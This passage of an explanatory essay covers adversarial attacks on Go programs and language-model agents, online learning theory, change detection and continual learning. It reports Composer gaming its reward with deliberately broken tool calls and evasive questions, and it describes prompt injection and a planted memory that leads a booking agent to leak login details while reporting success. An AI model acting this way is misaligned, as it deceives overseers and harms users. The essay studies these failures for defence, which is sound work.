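| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
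| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps but isn't a practical defence, because ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The adversary plays badly and loses to amateurs. KataGo's confidence did not warn of its losses, because its estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

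People had been playing against KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Finding the second one took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but exploiting it again took almost none. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer.

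### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the adversary that had previously won 97.3% of its games won none of 50, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new network. The retrained adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

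Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after more training, along with two others. They trained new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defence | KataGo's visits | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
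| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Another adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits without using rings. KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks to the training data in February 2024, before the May network.

In the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. Each version of KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had already played, though rarely in every game. The 42% in the table comes from the ninth adversary. The 81% comes from a separate adversary that had never played the earlier versions and took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. This separate adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, so the defence did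 make KataGo harder to attack.

The different network was a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's usual network works up from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suspected that this made it misjudge large rings. Since the new network was also vulnerable, Tseng and colleagues think the likely cause is training by self-play, where both sides share a weakness and neither exploits it. On this account, the ring positions that defeat KataGo were too rare in the problem distribution that its own play produced.

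Defence fails even though learning to stop any one attack takes little computing power. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to stop them. But the defender has to stop every variant, while the attacker needs only one that works. To a human player, the variants look much alike and are about equally easy to counter.

In the April 2025 version of their paper, Tseng and colleagues still conclude that none of the three defences withstands an attacker who adapts. The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, so these win rates may not apply to the KataGo of 2025 or 2026. Both Go papers suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of pure self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this in another two-player game. A newly trained opponent learned to win more than half its games against agents trained with every method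 tested, and population training did not clearly beat training two agents independently.

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a head start of two stones, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. Shin had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. He won that game by avoiding fights and securing territory, so it's evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength, not its resistance to targeted attacks.

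### Attacks on language-model agents

Agents built on language models read web pages, emails and files that strangers may have written. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, point to a basic weakness here, which is that current models don't reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. If a stranger's text contains instructions, the agent may follow them instead of the user's. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and several developers now publish how often it succeeds in their tests:

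| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, benchmark by the security company Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen, with safeguards | – | 57.1% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding tasks | 0% | 0% after 200 |
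| Claude Opus 4.8, a general test by Gray Swan | – | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, the same general test | – | 2.0% after 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's indirect tests | 3.8% | – |

The success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, rises thirteenfold between one attempt and 100. If the attempts were independent, the rate would reach 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The actual rise is smaller, probably because some test cases are easy to break and others are very hard. The Opus 4.6 rates, which VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, follow the same pattern. A single-attempt rate therefore badly understates the risk from a persistent attacker, and nobody can work out the true risk from that rate alone.

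Most developers still publish attack success rates only for single attempts, if they publish any. When VentureBeat compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in June 2026, only Anthropic gave rates for repeated attempts. OpenAI's August figures for three GPT-5.6 models, in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, range from 2.94% to 3.77% for indirect attacks. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 0.05% for direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker. If attempts were independent, a rate of 3.77% would give an attacker about an even chance of succeeding within 18 tries. The Claude results suggest that the real number of tries could be much higher.

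Newer models resist these attacks better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the success rate in similar scenarios is about 2.3%. That is reassuring for casual attacks, but less so for an attacker who can search for the exceptions. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

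Large contests with human attackers come closer to real conditions. Dziemian (2026) describes one that Gray Swan ran with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes for AI security. The 464 participants made over 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and some attacks succeeded against every model.

These rates are all averages over the attacks in a test, just as a benchmark score is an average over its tasks. Reweighting can't correct them for deployment, because attackers don't keep to a fixed mix of attacks. They switch to whatever works, so the success rate of the best available attack matters more than the average.

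### Guarantees without a distribution

A guarantee that assumes a fixed distribution can allow an agent to behave terribly on other sequences of problems. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent with two actions, one that always does harm and one that never does. After each action, the agent observes a 0 or a 1. It takes the harmful action as long as the observations alternate, and switches permanently to the harmless one the first time they don't.

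If the observations are independent flips of a coin, the alternating pattern soon breaks, and the agent takes the harmful action about twice on average, or less if the coin is heavily biased. It therefore has almost the best possible record for every such coin. But the agent will keep taking the harmful action forever if the observations keep alternating, whether an adversary supplies them or they come from a process that just happens to alternate.

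One alternative is to assume nothing about how the problems arise and to compare the agent with other strategies on the same problems. Suppose the shop has N ways of checking a refund claim and receives T claims. Each check has a loss on each claim, from 0 for a correct decision to 1 for the worst possible one. The usual comparison is with the best fixed strategy, meaning the single check that would have had the lowest total loss on those T claims:

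regret = (agent's total loss) − (total loss of the best fixed strategy)

The shop can't know in advance which check will be best. The adversary may set the losses in any way, and they need not follow any probability distribution. The shop can still guarantee that its regret per claim shrinks towards zero.

### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

The method that achieves this keeps a weight for each strategy:

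1. Give every strategy a weight of 1.
2. When a problem arrives, choose a strategy at random, with probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. Find out the loss that each strategy had, or would have had, on this problem.
4. Multiply each strategy's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small number called the learning rate. Then go back to step 2 for the next problem.

For N = 10 strategies and T = 10,000 problems, a good choice is η = √(8 ln N / T) ≈ 0.043. Each complete failure then cuts a strategy's weight by 4.2%. A strategy with 100 more failures than another has about 1.4% of the other's weight, so the agent rarely uses it.

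The proof tracks the total weight of all the strategies. Let A be the agent's total expected loss and L the total loss of the best strategy. When the agent's expected loss on a problem is a, the total weight falls to at most e^(−ηa + η²/8) times its previous value. It starts at N, so after T problems it is at most N × e^(−ηA + η²T/8). But the best strategy alone still has a weight of e^(−ηL), and the total can't be less than that. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

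A − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

A small η makes the agent slow to abandon bad strategies, and a large one makes it overreact to recent losses. With the η above, the two terms are equal and add up to

expected regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

For T = 10,000 and N = 10, the limit on regret is about 107, or 0.011 per problem. A million strategies would raise it only to 263, because N appears inside a logarithm. With four times as many problems, the limit per problem halves.

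The shop has to know how every check would have done. This is realistic if it eventually learns whether each claim was honest. If it sees only the loss of the check it used, it needs a variant such as Exp3, which estimates the missing losses. The limit for Exp3 is √(2TN ln N), which is about 679 in this example, or 0.068 per problem.

### Why the agent must randomise

If each strategy's losses come from a fixed distribution, the agent can use the strategy with the lowest average loss so far and occasionally try the others. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses this rule to prove that such problems are learnable.

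Suppose an agent has two strategies and always uses the one with fewer failures so far. An adversary who knows this rule can predict the agent's choice and send a problem on which that strategy fails and the other succeeds. Over 10,000 problems the agent fails every time, but only one strategy fails on each problem, so the better one fails at most 5,000 times. With ten strategies, the best would fail at most 1,000 times, so the agent would fail at least 9,000 more times than the best strategy. This difference is the agent's regret.

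The same trick works against any rule without randomness, because the adversary can run the rule too. If the agent draws its strategy at random, the adversary may know the probabilities but not the result of the draw. The guarantee therefore fails if the adversary can see which check the shop has chosen before writing the message.

An agent can have low regret and still fail often. If all ten checks miss the same kind of fraud, an adversary who sends only that kind makes the agent fail on every claim, with a regret of zero. An agent that chose among ten KataGo networks with the same blind spot would have the same problem. The algorithm finds the best strategy on the list, so someone still has to include a good one.

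### Comparison with a moving target

The best fixed strategy can also be a very weak standard. Suppose one check is perfect for the first 5,000 claims and fails on the next 5,000, while another does the reverse. Either check alone fails 5,000 times, but switching once at the right moment would avoid every failure. A stricter standard is whichever strategy has the lowest expected loss on each problem.

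No agent can do well by that comparison if the best strategy changes unpredictably on every problem, so the guarantee has to depend on the amount of change. Between each problem and the next, some strategy's expected loss changes the most. The total change over T problems, V_T, is the sum of these largest changes. V_T is 1 in the example with one switch.

A simple method is to run multiplicative weights on blocks of m problems and to forget everything at the start of each block. Two costs then add up:

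regret ≤ T√(ln N / (2m)) + 2mV_T

The first term is the loss from starting to learn again in each of the T/m blocks. The second is the loss from comparing with one fixed strategy within a block when the best strategy may have changed. For T = 10,000, N = 10 and V_T = 1, the best block length is about 190 problems, and the limit is about 1,160, or 0.12 per problem. That is roughly eleven times the limit for comparison with one fixed strategy.

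With the best block length, the limit grows as V_T^(1/3) × T^(2/3). In 2014, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi proved that regret must grow at about this rate for any method when the agent sees only the loss of the strategy it used. They also showed that restarting at regular intervals comes close to this rate.

If the total change, V_T, stays at 1 while the number of problems, T, grows eightfold, the limit on regret grows fourfold and the limit per problem halves. But if change continues at 0.0001 per problem, V_T grows in proportion to T, and so does the limit on regret. In the example, the limit stays at 0.12 per problem however long the agent runs. Like the minimum error of counting in a drifting stream, it depends on the cube root of the rate of change. Against an adversary who can reverse the losses at every step, V_T can be as large as T, which makes the limit useless.

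### Adversaries who react

Ordinary regret takes the problems that arrived as given. This makes it misleading when the agent's past actions influenced them. Suppose the shop can check refund claims quickly or thoroughly, and fraudsters turn up only when the previous check was quick. The average losses per claim are:

| Previous check | Loss if this check is quick | Loss if this check is thorough |
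|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The thorough check adds 0.1 to the loss on every claim because it annoys honest customers. An agent that always checks quickly loses about 5,000 over 10,000 claims. Thorough checks would have lost 6,000 on those same claims, so the agent's regret is zero. Yet an agent that always checked thoroughly would have lost only about 2,000, because the fraudsters would have stayed away. Multiplicative weights would learn to check quickly here, even though that leads to the larger loss.

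In 2012, Arora, Dekel and Tewari proposed a better measure called policy regret. It compares the agent's losses with those another strategy would have had on the problems the adversary would have chosen in response to that strategy. Here the policy regret is about 3,000. If the adversary reacts only to the agent's last few actions, the agent can keep policy regret low by sticking with each strategy long enough to see how the adversary reacts.

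If the adversary's memory is unlimited, no method can guarantee low policy regret. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an extreme case in which the agent's first action determines whether it gets the smallest or the largest possible loss forever. If the agent can't tell which action leads to which outcome, it will do badly in at least one of the two possible worlds. A milder example is a customer who leaves for good after one bad answer.

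An adversary who knows how the agent learns can also hold back for a while to teach it the wrong lesson. A fraudster might make 50 honest claims so that a shop's agent learns that thorough checks are unnecessary, and then submit false ones.

### The cost of designing for the worst input

The shop could prevent wrong refunds by having a person approve every reply. Suppose approval costs 50 cents per message and each wrong refund costs $200. On ordinary traffic, one wrong refund in 10,000 messages works out to 2 cents per message, so approval would cost 25 times what it saves. Approval breaks even once attacks make up about 0.24% of messages, or 24 out of 10,000. An attacker who has found a message that works can easily send that many.

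The shop can't use the number of attacks to decide whether to require approval, because that number depends on its decision. If it doesn't require approval, one successful attack encourages many more. Requiring approval makes attackers give up, and after a year with few attacks in the log, the requirement looks like a waste of money. It makes more sense to base the decision on what an attacker could gain and how hard it would be to find a failure.

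Designing for the worst input worsens performance on other inputs, even when it works. The scheduling solver that set C_0, the best guarantee without information about the customer, took 4 seconds on hospital problems that a specialist solved in one. Most users of most agents are not attackers, and the extra caution would give all of them worse performance.

In Go, the patch seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play only slightly. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version without search, and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits. But Go may be an unusually favourable case. Tseng and colleagues point out that playing well on average and playing safely don't fundamentally conflict in Go, because perfect play would do both. A shop's agent does face such a conflict, because some honest claims look just like fraud.

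Pure worst-case reasoning can also leave an agent without a sensible plan when things go well. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes agents that know a few laws about their environment and assume that a malevolent opponent controls everything else. Such an agent learns that a hot stove burns and stops touching it. If it then has more good luck than any law it knows would allow, its guarantee no longer constrains what it does, even if it touches the stove again. Researchers have proposed giving the agent further laws that limit how bad the rest of the world is, but the essay finds problems with this and calls the guarantees so far pretty weak.

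### Trusted and untrusted inputs

The shop can design for the average case where only trusted people can influence the input, and for the worst case where strangers can. Reports that its own staff request in a fixed format could go to a fast, specialised agent, since its rare failures will stay rare. Customers' messages need an agent that remains safe even if someone has searched for inputs that make it fail.

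The division between trusted and untrusted text has to apply to each piece of text, because a trusted user's request often includes a stranger's words. When an employee asks the agent to summarise an email, the request is trusted but the email isn't. The division also can't follow problem classes, because summarising an email that hides an attack still counts as "summarise an email". The success rate within that class may therefore fall sharply even though the mix of problems stays the same.

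Some defences try to teach the model to tell trusted instructions from untrusted text. Syed and colleagues describe instruction hierarchies, which train a model to give more weight to instructions from trusted sources, and context isolation, which keeps untrusted text separate. Since models still confuse the two at times, other defences limit the damage by restricting the tools an agent can use. The shop might let its agent read anything a customer sends but require a person to approve any refund above $50. If 3% of messages lead to such a refund, approval costs an average of 1.5 cents per message, compared with 50 cents if a person checked every message. Each successful attack then gains at most $50 instead of $200.

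A limit like this works no matter what the attacker writes, as long as ordinary software enforces it and the agent can't change it. The attacker can still collect $50 many times, so the shop also needs a limit on the daily total. How strict the safeguards should be depends on what the agent can damage. Syed and colleagues argue that a scheduling assistant shouldn't need the same safeguards as a clinical agent, and Willison advises against deploying an agent where prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

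## Detecting change and choosing between fixed and learning agents

A cap on refunds works no matter what customers write, but most of an agent's performance depends on the problems it gets. Its developer needs to detect when those problems change and decide whether the agent should change with them.

### Comparing recent problems with older ones

The simplest check compares the share of each problem type in a recent window with its share in a reference period when the agent worked well. Suppose bug fixes made up 30% of a coding agent's problems over a long reference period, and their share then rises to 35%. In a window of 2,000 independent problems, a share of 30% has a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, so a five-point rise is unlikely to be chance. In a window of 200, the standard error is 3.2 points, and the same rise could easily be chance. But the larger window takes ten times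 as long to fill with new problems.

Checking each window separately also ignores evidence that accumulates across windows. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) makes this criticism of the Shewhart chart, an early method from factory quality control that judges each observation or batch alone. Five batches in a row with slightly more bug fixes than expected are strong evidence of a change, even if no single batch would raise an alarm.

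### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) rule, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence from one problem to the next. The developer chooses the old share and a new share that would matter, here 30% and 35%. A score W starts at zero and changes after every problem:

W ← max(0, W + ln(probability of this class after the change / probability before it))

Each bug fix adds ln(0.35/0.30) = 0.154 to the score W, and every other problem subtracts 0.074. W can't fall below zero, so a long period without change doesn't build up a deficit that would delay a later alarm. The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold b.

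While the true share is 30%, the evidence from each problem averages 0.3 × 0.154 − 0.7 × 0.074 = −0.0056, so the score stays near zero. Once the share is 35%, the average is +0.0058, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, between the new mix and the old one.

The threshold determines how often false alarms occur. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give the standard result that b = ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ problems before a false alarm. For one false alarm per 100,000 problems, b is 11.5. As *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains, each problem after the change supplies D units of evidence on average, so the delay is roughly

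ln γ / D = 11.5 / 0.0058 ≈ 2,000 problems

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no method can beat this formula in the limit of very rare false alarms, and that CUSUM matches it. When false alarms are less rare, the formula can give a threshold that is higher than necessary. In this example, a threshold of 11.5 would give a false alarm less than once in ten million problems. If the developer used simulation to find the threshold that gives one false alarm per 100,000 problems, the threshold would be a little over 6 and the average delay would be 900 to 1,000 problems.

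The delay depends heavily on the size of the change:

| Share after the change | Evidence per problem | Delay by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 32.5% | 0.0015 | 7,900 problems |
| 35% | 0.0058 | 2,000 problems |
| 40% | 0.0226 | 510 problems |

Halving the change roughly quadruples the delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 20%, because γ appears inside a logarithm.

In a single run, CUSUM can detect a change much faster or slower than it does on average. Xie and colleagues show a simulated measurement whose mean rises by a tenth of its standard deviation after 500 observations, which is too little to see in a plot. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raises the alarm 60 observations later, although the average delay at this threshold is about 250. A threshold of 1 would have been quicker, but it produced a false alarm at observation 112.

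Monitoring a whole mix takes two scores per class, because a rule designed to detect a rise in a class's share won't respond to a fall. With 20 classes there are 40 scores. If each gives one false alarm per 100,000 problems, the developer gets a false alarm about every 2,500 problems. Reducing the combined rate to one per 100,000 lengthens the detection delay in the example from 2,000 problems to about 2,600.

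The calculations also assume that problems arrive independently of one another. A run of ten bug fixes from one programmer adds 1.54 to the score in an afternoon, so bursts like this cause extra false alarms unless the developer counts each session only once. Weekly cycles would also cause false alarms unless the rule compares each day with the same day in earlier weeks.

### Alarms and performance

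An alarm that the mix of tasks has changed doesn't show that performance fell. If an agent succeeds on 95% of bug fixes and 60% of everything else, a rise in bug fixes from 30% to 35% of its tasks increases its overall success rate by 1.75 percentage points.

Performance can also fall without triggering an alarm. The online shop's shorter return period didn't show up in customers' messages, so the shop has to monitor outcomes. Suppose staff check one reply in 50, and the agent's failure rate rises from 10% to 20%. Each check then provides 0.044 units of evidence. If the shop accepts one false alarm per 2,000 checks (100,000 messages), it would take about 170 checks (8,600 messages) to detect the rise. It would be much quicker to tell the agent about the new policy on the day it starts. Developers can learn of many such changes in advance from the people who make them.

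### Recovering the mix without new labels

If only the mix has changed, a developer can measure the new shares without anyone labelling new problems. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, do this by correcting for a classifier's known errors, as in the earlier examples. Let q(y) be the new share of class y, and let p(ŷ | y) be the probability that the classifier gives the label ŷ to a problem from class y. The developer measures these probabilities, which form the error matrix, on old labelled problems. As long as the problems inside each class stay the same, so do the error rates, and therefore

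q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ | y) × q(y), summed over the classes y

The developer can measure the left side, the share of new problems that get the label ŷ, and then solve the equations for the new shares.

Suppose the shop's classifier has these error rates:

| | Refund requests | Other messages |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "refund" | 90% | 20% |
| Labelled "other" | 10% | 80% |

When refund requests made up 20% of messages, the classifier labelled 0.9 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 34% of messages "refund". If it now labels 48% of messages "refund", the true share r satisfies 0.9r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.48, so r is 40%.

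The shop can use the new shares to forecast the agent's success rate and to correct how the agent reads ambiguous messages. Refund requests are now twice as common as before, and other messages are 0.75 times as common, so a message that used to have a 40% chance of being a refund request now has a 64% chance. Lipton and colleagues make this correction by retraining the classifier on its old examples, weighted by these ratios.

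The method still fails if there are unseen classes, and it needs a classifier that can tell the known ones apart. With 1,000 new messages, the measured share has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Solving the equation divides this by 0.9 − 0.2, which gives a standard error of 2.3 points for the estimated true share. If the classifier labelled 55% of refund requests and 45% of other messages "refund", the standard error would be 16 points, and the estimate would be nearly useless.

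Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used the same correction for screening tests in 1966. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes later variants, including one that makes the estimated ratios less erratic by pulling them towards 1. In tests on images of digits and everyday objects, Lipton and colleagues' version estimated the shares accurately. But they created the shifts by resampling the images class by class, which guaranteed that nothing changed within a class.

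Without that guarantee, the correction can fail completely. Suppose the shop opens its phone line just as refund requests double to 40% of messages, and transcription errors cause the classifier to recognise only 55% of those requests. It then labels 0.55 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 34% of messages "refund", the same as before. An alarm based on its labels does not go off, and the equation still puts refund requests at 20% of messages.

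Lipton and colleagues suggest checking for this by reweighting the old examples to match the estimated mix and comparing their content with that of the new problems. The transcription errors would cause a mismatch, but a shorter return period would not.

### The argument for agents that never stop learning

After detecting a change, a developer still has to decide what to do about it. Behdin and colleagues argue that many agents should make the adjustment themselves, continuously. Their argument covers reinforcement-learning agents in what they call measurable deployment, where an agent with limited capacity still receives a reward signal after release. It runs roughly as follows:

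1. The situations an agent meets keep changing after release, because of its own actions, outside events, new goals, and circumstances that its training never included.
2. The world is too complex for the agent to find a fixed way of acting that is best in all these situations, as the big world hypothesis suggests.
3. So an agent that settles on a fixed way of acting could always do better.
4. The reward signal shows the agent how well it is doing, so it can use the signal to improve.
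5. So the best agent never stops learning. By a definition that Abel and colleagues proposed in 2023, this makes the task a continual reinforcement-learning problem.
6. Developers should therefore deploy agents that keep learning.

Behdin and colleagues accept that the premise about complexity has exceptions. A program that has provably solved checkers, for example, gains nothing from further learning.

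The argument is weakest where it infers actual improvement from room for improvement. A learning agent responds to noise in its feedback as well as to real change. The earlier moving average, which adjusted by 1% after each problem, had an error of about 3.2 points when the true share was a steady 30%. If the true share changed but stayed within a point of 30%, a fixed estimate of 30% would do better, even though it would almost always be slightly wrong. Continual learning helps when real changes are large compared with the errors that learning introduces, and the argument doesn't establish how often that happens.

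Behdin and colleagues support the argument with a simulation in which an agent swings a hinged rod upright while rust gradually increases the friction in the joint. They saved a copy of the agent every 30,000 steps and ran each copy without further learning. Without rust, the later copies matched the agent that kept learning, but with rust, the copies got worse as friction increased. They repeated the test 30 times and found the same trend. The simulation shows that a frozen agent can fail when its environment drifts. However, they never retrained the copies, so the test doesn't compare continual learning with retraining, its most common alternative.

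### Cursor Tab

One of the paper's main examples is Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate its training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, showing it earns on average

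0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model gets the highest expected reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects users' reactions, and uses them for the next training step. Each release and round of data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. The number of accepted suggestions per request therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the benefit came from leaving out suggestions that users didn't want.

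These figures don't isolate the value of continual learning, because Cursor compared the new model with the previous one. The gain may have come from some training on users' reactions rather than continued training, in which case a model that stopped learning afterwards would have kept it. A better test would freeze a copy of the new model and compare it a few weeks later with the version that kept learning.

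The short cycle isn't evidence of rapid change either, because Cursor's training method needs users' reactions to the current version of the model. Every update therefore requires fresh data, even if users' behaviour stays the same. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement comes from the method. GitHub, which offers a rival tool, used reinforcement learning with an automatic grader instead of live reactions, so reinforcement learning for these tools doesn't always depend on continuous deployment.

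### Lyft

Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers learns much faster. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe how it estimates V, the amount a driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. Leaving out cancellations and the discount for later earnings, the value of a trip is

fare + V(destination) − V(start)

Suppose drivers at a trip's starting point can expect to earn $225, and a $45 trip takes them somewhere they can expect to earn $200. The trip is then worth $245, which is $20 more than the average alternative. Every few seconds, the system chooses matches with high total value, then moves V(start) a fraction of the way towards the value it observed. With a learning rate of 0.1, this trip would raise V(start) from $225 to $227.

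Lyft tested the system by switching it on and off for whole regions at a time, because two groups of passengers in the same region would have drawn on the same drivers. With the new system on, 13% fewer ride requests went without a driver, and passengers cancelled 3% fewer requests. Lyft estimated, using internal models, that the system brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue.

The experiment is good evidence for the new system as a whole, but that system did two things the old one did not. It considered where each trip would leave the driver, and it kept updating its estimates. The $30 million could therefore come mostly from looking ahead rather than from the updating. One of the researchers told Kellogg Insight (2023) that the improvement came from using drivers better, which fits either explanation. A third version that looked ahead but kept its estimates fixed for a week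 or a month would have separated the two effects. This is realistic, since Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a system that learns similar values offline and retrains periodically.

Much of the variation in Lyft's estimates follows daily and weekly cycles, which a fixed table with an entry for each hour of the week could capture. The estimates also responded to less regular changes, such as in Miami, where they rose above the previous week's values on New Year's Eve and came back down several days later. Azagirre and colleagues don't report how much revenue came from such adjustments.

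### Objections and replies

One objection Behdin and colleagues discuss is that scheduled retraining already adapts agents to change. They agree that retraining is a form of learning, but say that because people decide when it happens, performance falls between that of fixed and learning agents.

That loss is small when the mix drifts slowly. Suppose the mix moves by 0.03 a month, as in the chat data, and no agent's success rates differ by more than 35 points between classes. Over a month, the old agent's overall success can fall by at most about 1 point, and a replacement's can rise by at most about 1 point. Monthly retraining therefore loses at most about 2 points just before each update. The reply is stronger when right answers or tools change, because an outdated agent may then fail on a whole class at once.

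Another objection is that broad training before release may prepare an agent for almost anything. Behdin and colleagues reply that such training gives the agent a good start but can't cover everything that happens later. This is plainly true of new facts, such as next year's return policy. But an agent can read a new policy without changing its weights, so the reply doesn't show that the weights have to keep changing.

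Feedback can also be missing or wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner gets detailed feedback in the factory and very little in a home. Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to cases where the reward exists and can be trusted, which is a bigger concession than it may seem. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that concentrating on acceptance rates could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues found two ways in which Composer earned reward without helping users:

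- Cursor's training discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. If success earns +1 and failure −1, a task with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, so getting it discarded is an improvement.
- Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Cursor found that the editing rate would have dropped steeply if it had left the reward unchanged.

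Cursor corrected both problems, and Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to notice with real users than in simulations. That may be true when the users are programmers, who soon see whether code works. The argument is less convincing for an agent that gives medical or legal advice, since its users may be pleased with a wrong answer for months.

The last objection to learning agents is about safety, since a developer can test a fixed agent thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that the world changes around a fixed agent, so old test results stop applying. They recommend continuous monitoring with a fallback version ready. They are right that the world changes, but a learning agent itself changes as well.

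Developers can combine learning with testing. Cursor runs every new version of Composer through its test sets before release, even though it can release one every five hours. Small losses could still get through, because a success rate near 60% on a test of 1,000 independent tasks has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the test can't detect a loss of 0.1 points. Twenty such losses in a row could happen in about four days and would add up to 2 points, so it makes sense to compare each new version with a much older one as well as with the latest.

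### Forgetting, lost plasticity and planted data

A network that keeps learning can lose useful knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It can also become less able to learn anything new, which they call loss of plasticity. Kumar and colleagues point out that forgetting matters only if the information will be useful again. The shop's agent can safely forget a discontinued kettle, but if it forgets how to handle the January returns, it will perform worse every January.

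Dohare and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that a deep network trained with standard methods on a long series of tasks can gradually lose plasticity, until it learns no better than a shallow one. Continually resetting a few little-used units prevented this. Their networks were far smaller than current language models, so the result shows that the problem exists but not how quickly it would affect a deployed agent.

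Periodically retraining an agent from scratch avoids the loss of plasticity. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that trains a new network each month on the previous twelve months of data. This wastes the earlier training, and the agent can't learn any skill that requires more than a year of data.

Learning from users also gives an adversary a way to change the agent for everyone. Suppose Cursor Tab used its simplified reward, and ordinary users accepted an insecure piece of code 20% of the time. The model would learn not to suggest it. If an attacker's accounts supplied 7% of the reactions and always accepted the code, the acceptance rate would be 0.93 × 20% + 7% = 25.6%, and the model would learn to show it to everyone. For a rare kind of suggestion, 7% of the reactions might be only a few dozen clicks. A company could make this hypothetical attack harder by limiting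 each account's influence.

Planted data can also affect an agent whose weights never change. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes persistent memory, which stores past solutions, users' preferences and reusable procedures, as a standard part of deployed agents. It cites attacks that plant a false memory through a single tool call or a web page the agent reads. The false memory can then divert later tasks unrelated to the attacker.

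In one example, an agent that books flights retrieves five memories, one of which looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address. The agent sends the customer's login details there and reports a successful booking. Filters that look for odd wording would have been more likely to flag a different memory, which was harmless.

To find the real cause, Pan and colleagues replay the task several times, making one memory harmless each time, and check whether the outcome changes. Replaying is too slow during a live task, so they use the replays to train a faster model that flags risky memories in advance.

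### Adapting without changing the weights

Language-model agents can adapt while their weights stay fixed. They can use information in the current prompt, such as a correction from the user (in-context adaptation), search documents that other people maintain (retrieval), or write their own records and look them up later (memory).

These methods suit changes that someone can put into words. When the shop shortens its return period, one edit to the policy document can take effect with the next message. Training the same rule into the agent's weights would take many examples, and the agent might still sometimes apply the old rule. Mistakes in documents and memories are also easier to undo. The shop can delete a false record once someone finds it, whereas removing a false lesson from the weights may mean going back to an earlier version of the agent and losing everything it has learned since.

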